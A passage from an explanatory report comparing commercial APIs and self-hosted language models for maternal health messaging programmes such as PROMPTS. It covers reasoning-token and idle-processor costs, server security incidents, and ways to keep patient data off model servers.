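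Hidden reasoning and idle processors could change the result considerably. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. At 10,000 messages a day, an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per message would raise the large model's bill from $2,475 to $6,975 a month. Self-hosting also becomes expensive if the processors sit idle. A Kenyan start-up estimates that its hosted model costs about $0.20 per query, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan AI startup bets on local dialects as proof gap remains*. A processor that costs $720 a month would cost that much per answer if it handled only 120 questions a day.

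For a large service, the choice of hosting has little effect on the budget. Hamilton puts the cost of PROMPTS at 74 cents per mother, and Williams cites a later estimate of about $2.50, which may include more of the programme's costs. With some 700,000 users a year, even the lower figure comes to about $518,000 a year. At 10,000 messages a day, the difference in cost between rented processors and the large commercial model is $840 a month, or about 2% of that yearly total over a full year. A service of this size can therefore choose mainly on privacy and the quality of the answers.

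### Can a small team keep the server safe?

Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, present on-premises models as a way to ensure data security. But a small charity that hosts its own model can't match a large provider's security staff. If its only engineer is ill when a serious software flaw becomes public, the server may stay unprotected for a week.

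In 2025, security researchers at Cisco found more than 1,100 servers on the open internet running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosted models. Outsiders could use the models on about a fifth of them without a password. The researchers did not show that these servers held patients' messages, but a health programme could easily leave its own server open in the same way.

Large providers have serious security failures too. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including American government departments. Renting from a large company also leaves much of the security work with the customer. In 2019, an attacker exploited a firewall that the bank Capital One had set up badly and copied the data of about 100 million people from the bank's storage on Amazon's cloud. A charity could make such an error whether it uses a commercial API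 or runs its own model, because in both cases it has a patient database to protect.

Keeping a service working is also part of protecting patients, and small faults can be hard to detect. Williams reports that PROMPTS' response time in Ghana rose over a month from under 2 seconds to a peak of 45 seconds. Ordinary monitoring missed the problem because no machine was offline. Jacaranda found the cause because it was tracking response times and had engineers who could investigate. About 5% of its 27,000 Ghanaian users had no recorded pregnancy status, and the software kept trying to process their incomplete records. A programme without such engineers might have bought more processors and left the fault in place.

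No study appears to have compared how often health programmes lose data from their own servers and from large providers. But a programme can make its model server much less attractive to thieves. The server can receive each message with a code in place of the phone number, generate an answer, and then immediately delete the message and the answer. It can also accept connections only from the programme's main system and keep no logs of the text. Someone who broke in could read messages as they arrived, but would find no old conversations.

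A programme that can't manage this reliably should use an API with a no-retention contract, if national law allows it. A health ministry or a group of charities could also share one well-staffed server and split the cost of night cover. Shared hosting would suit countries with little computing of their own. Vota cites an African telecoms official who said in 2024 that all of sub-Saharan Africa had less cloud capacity than Switzerland. Each programme should still keep its own patient database and send the shared server only coded messages, so that one stolen password could not expose every programme's patients.
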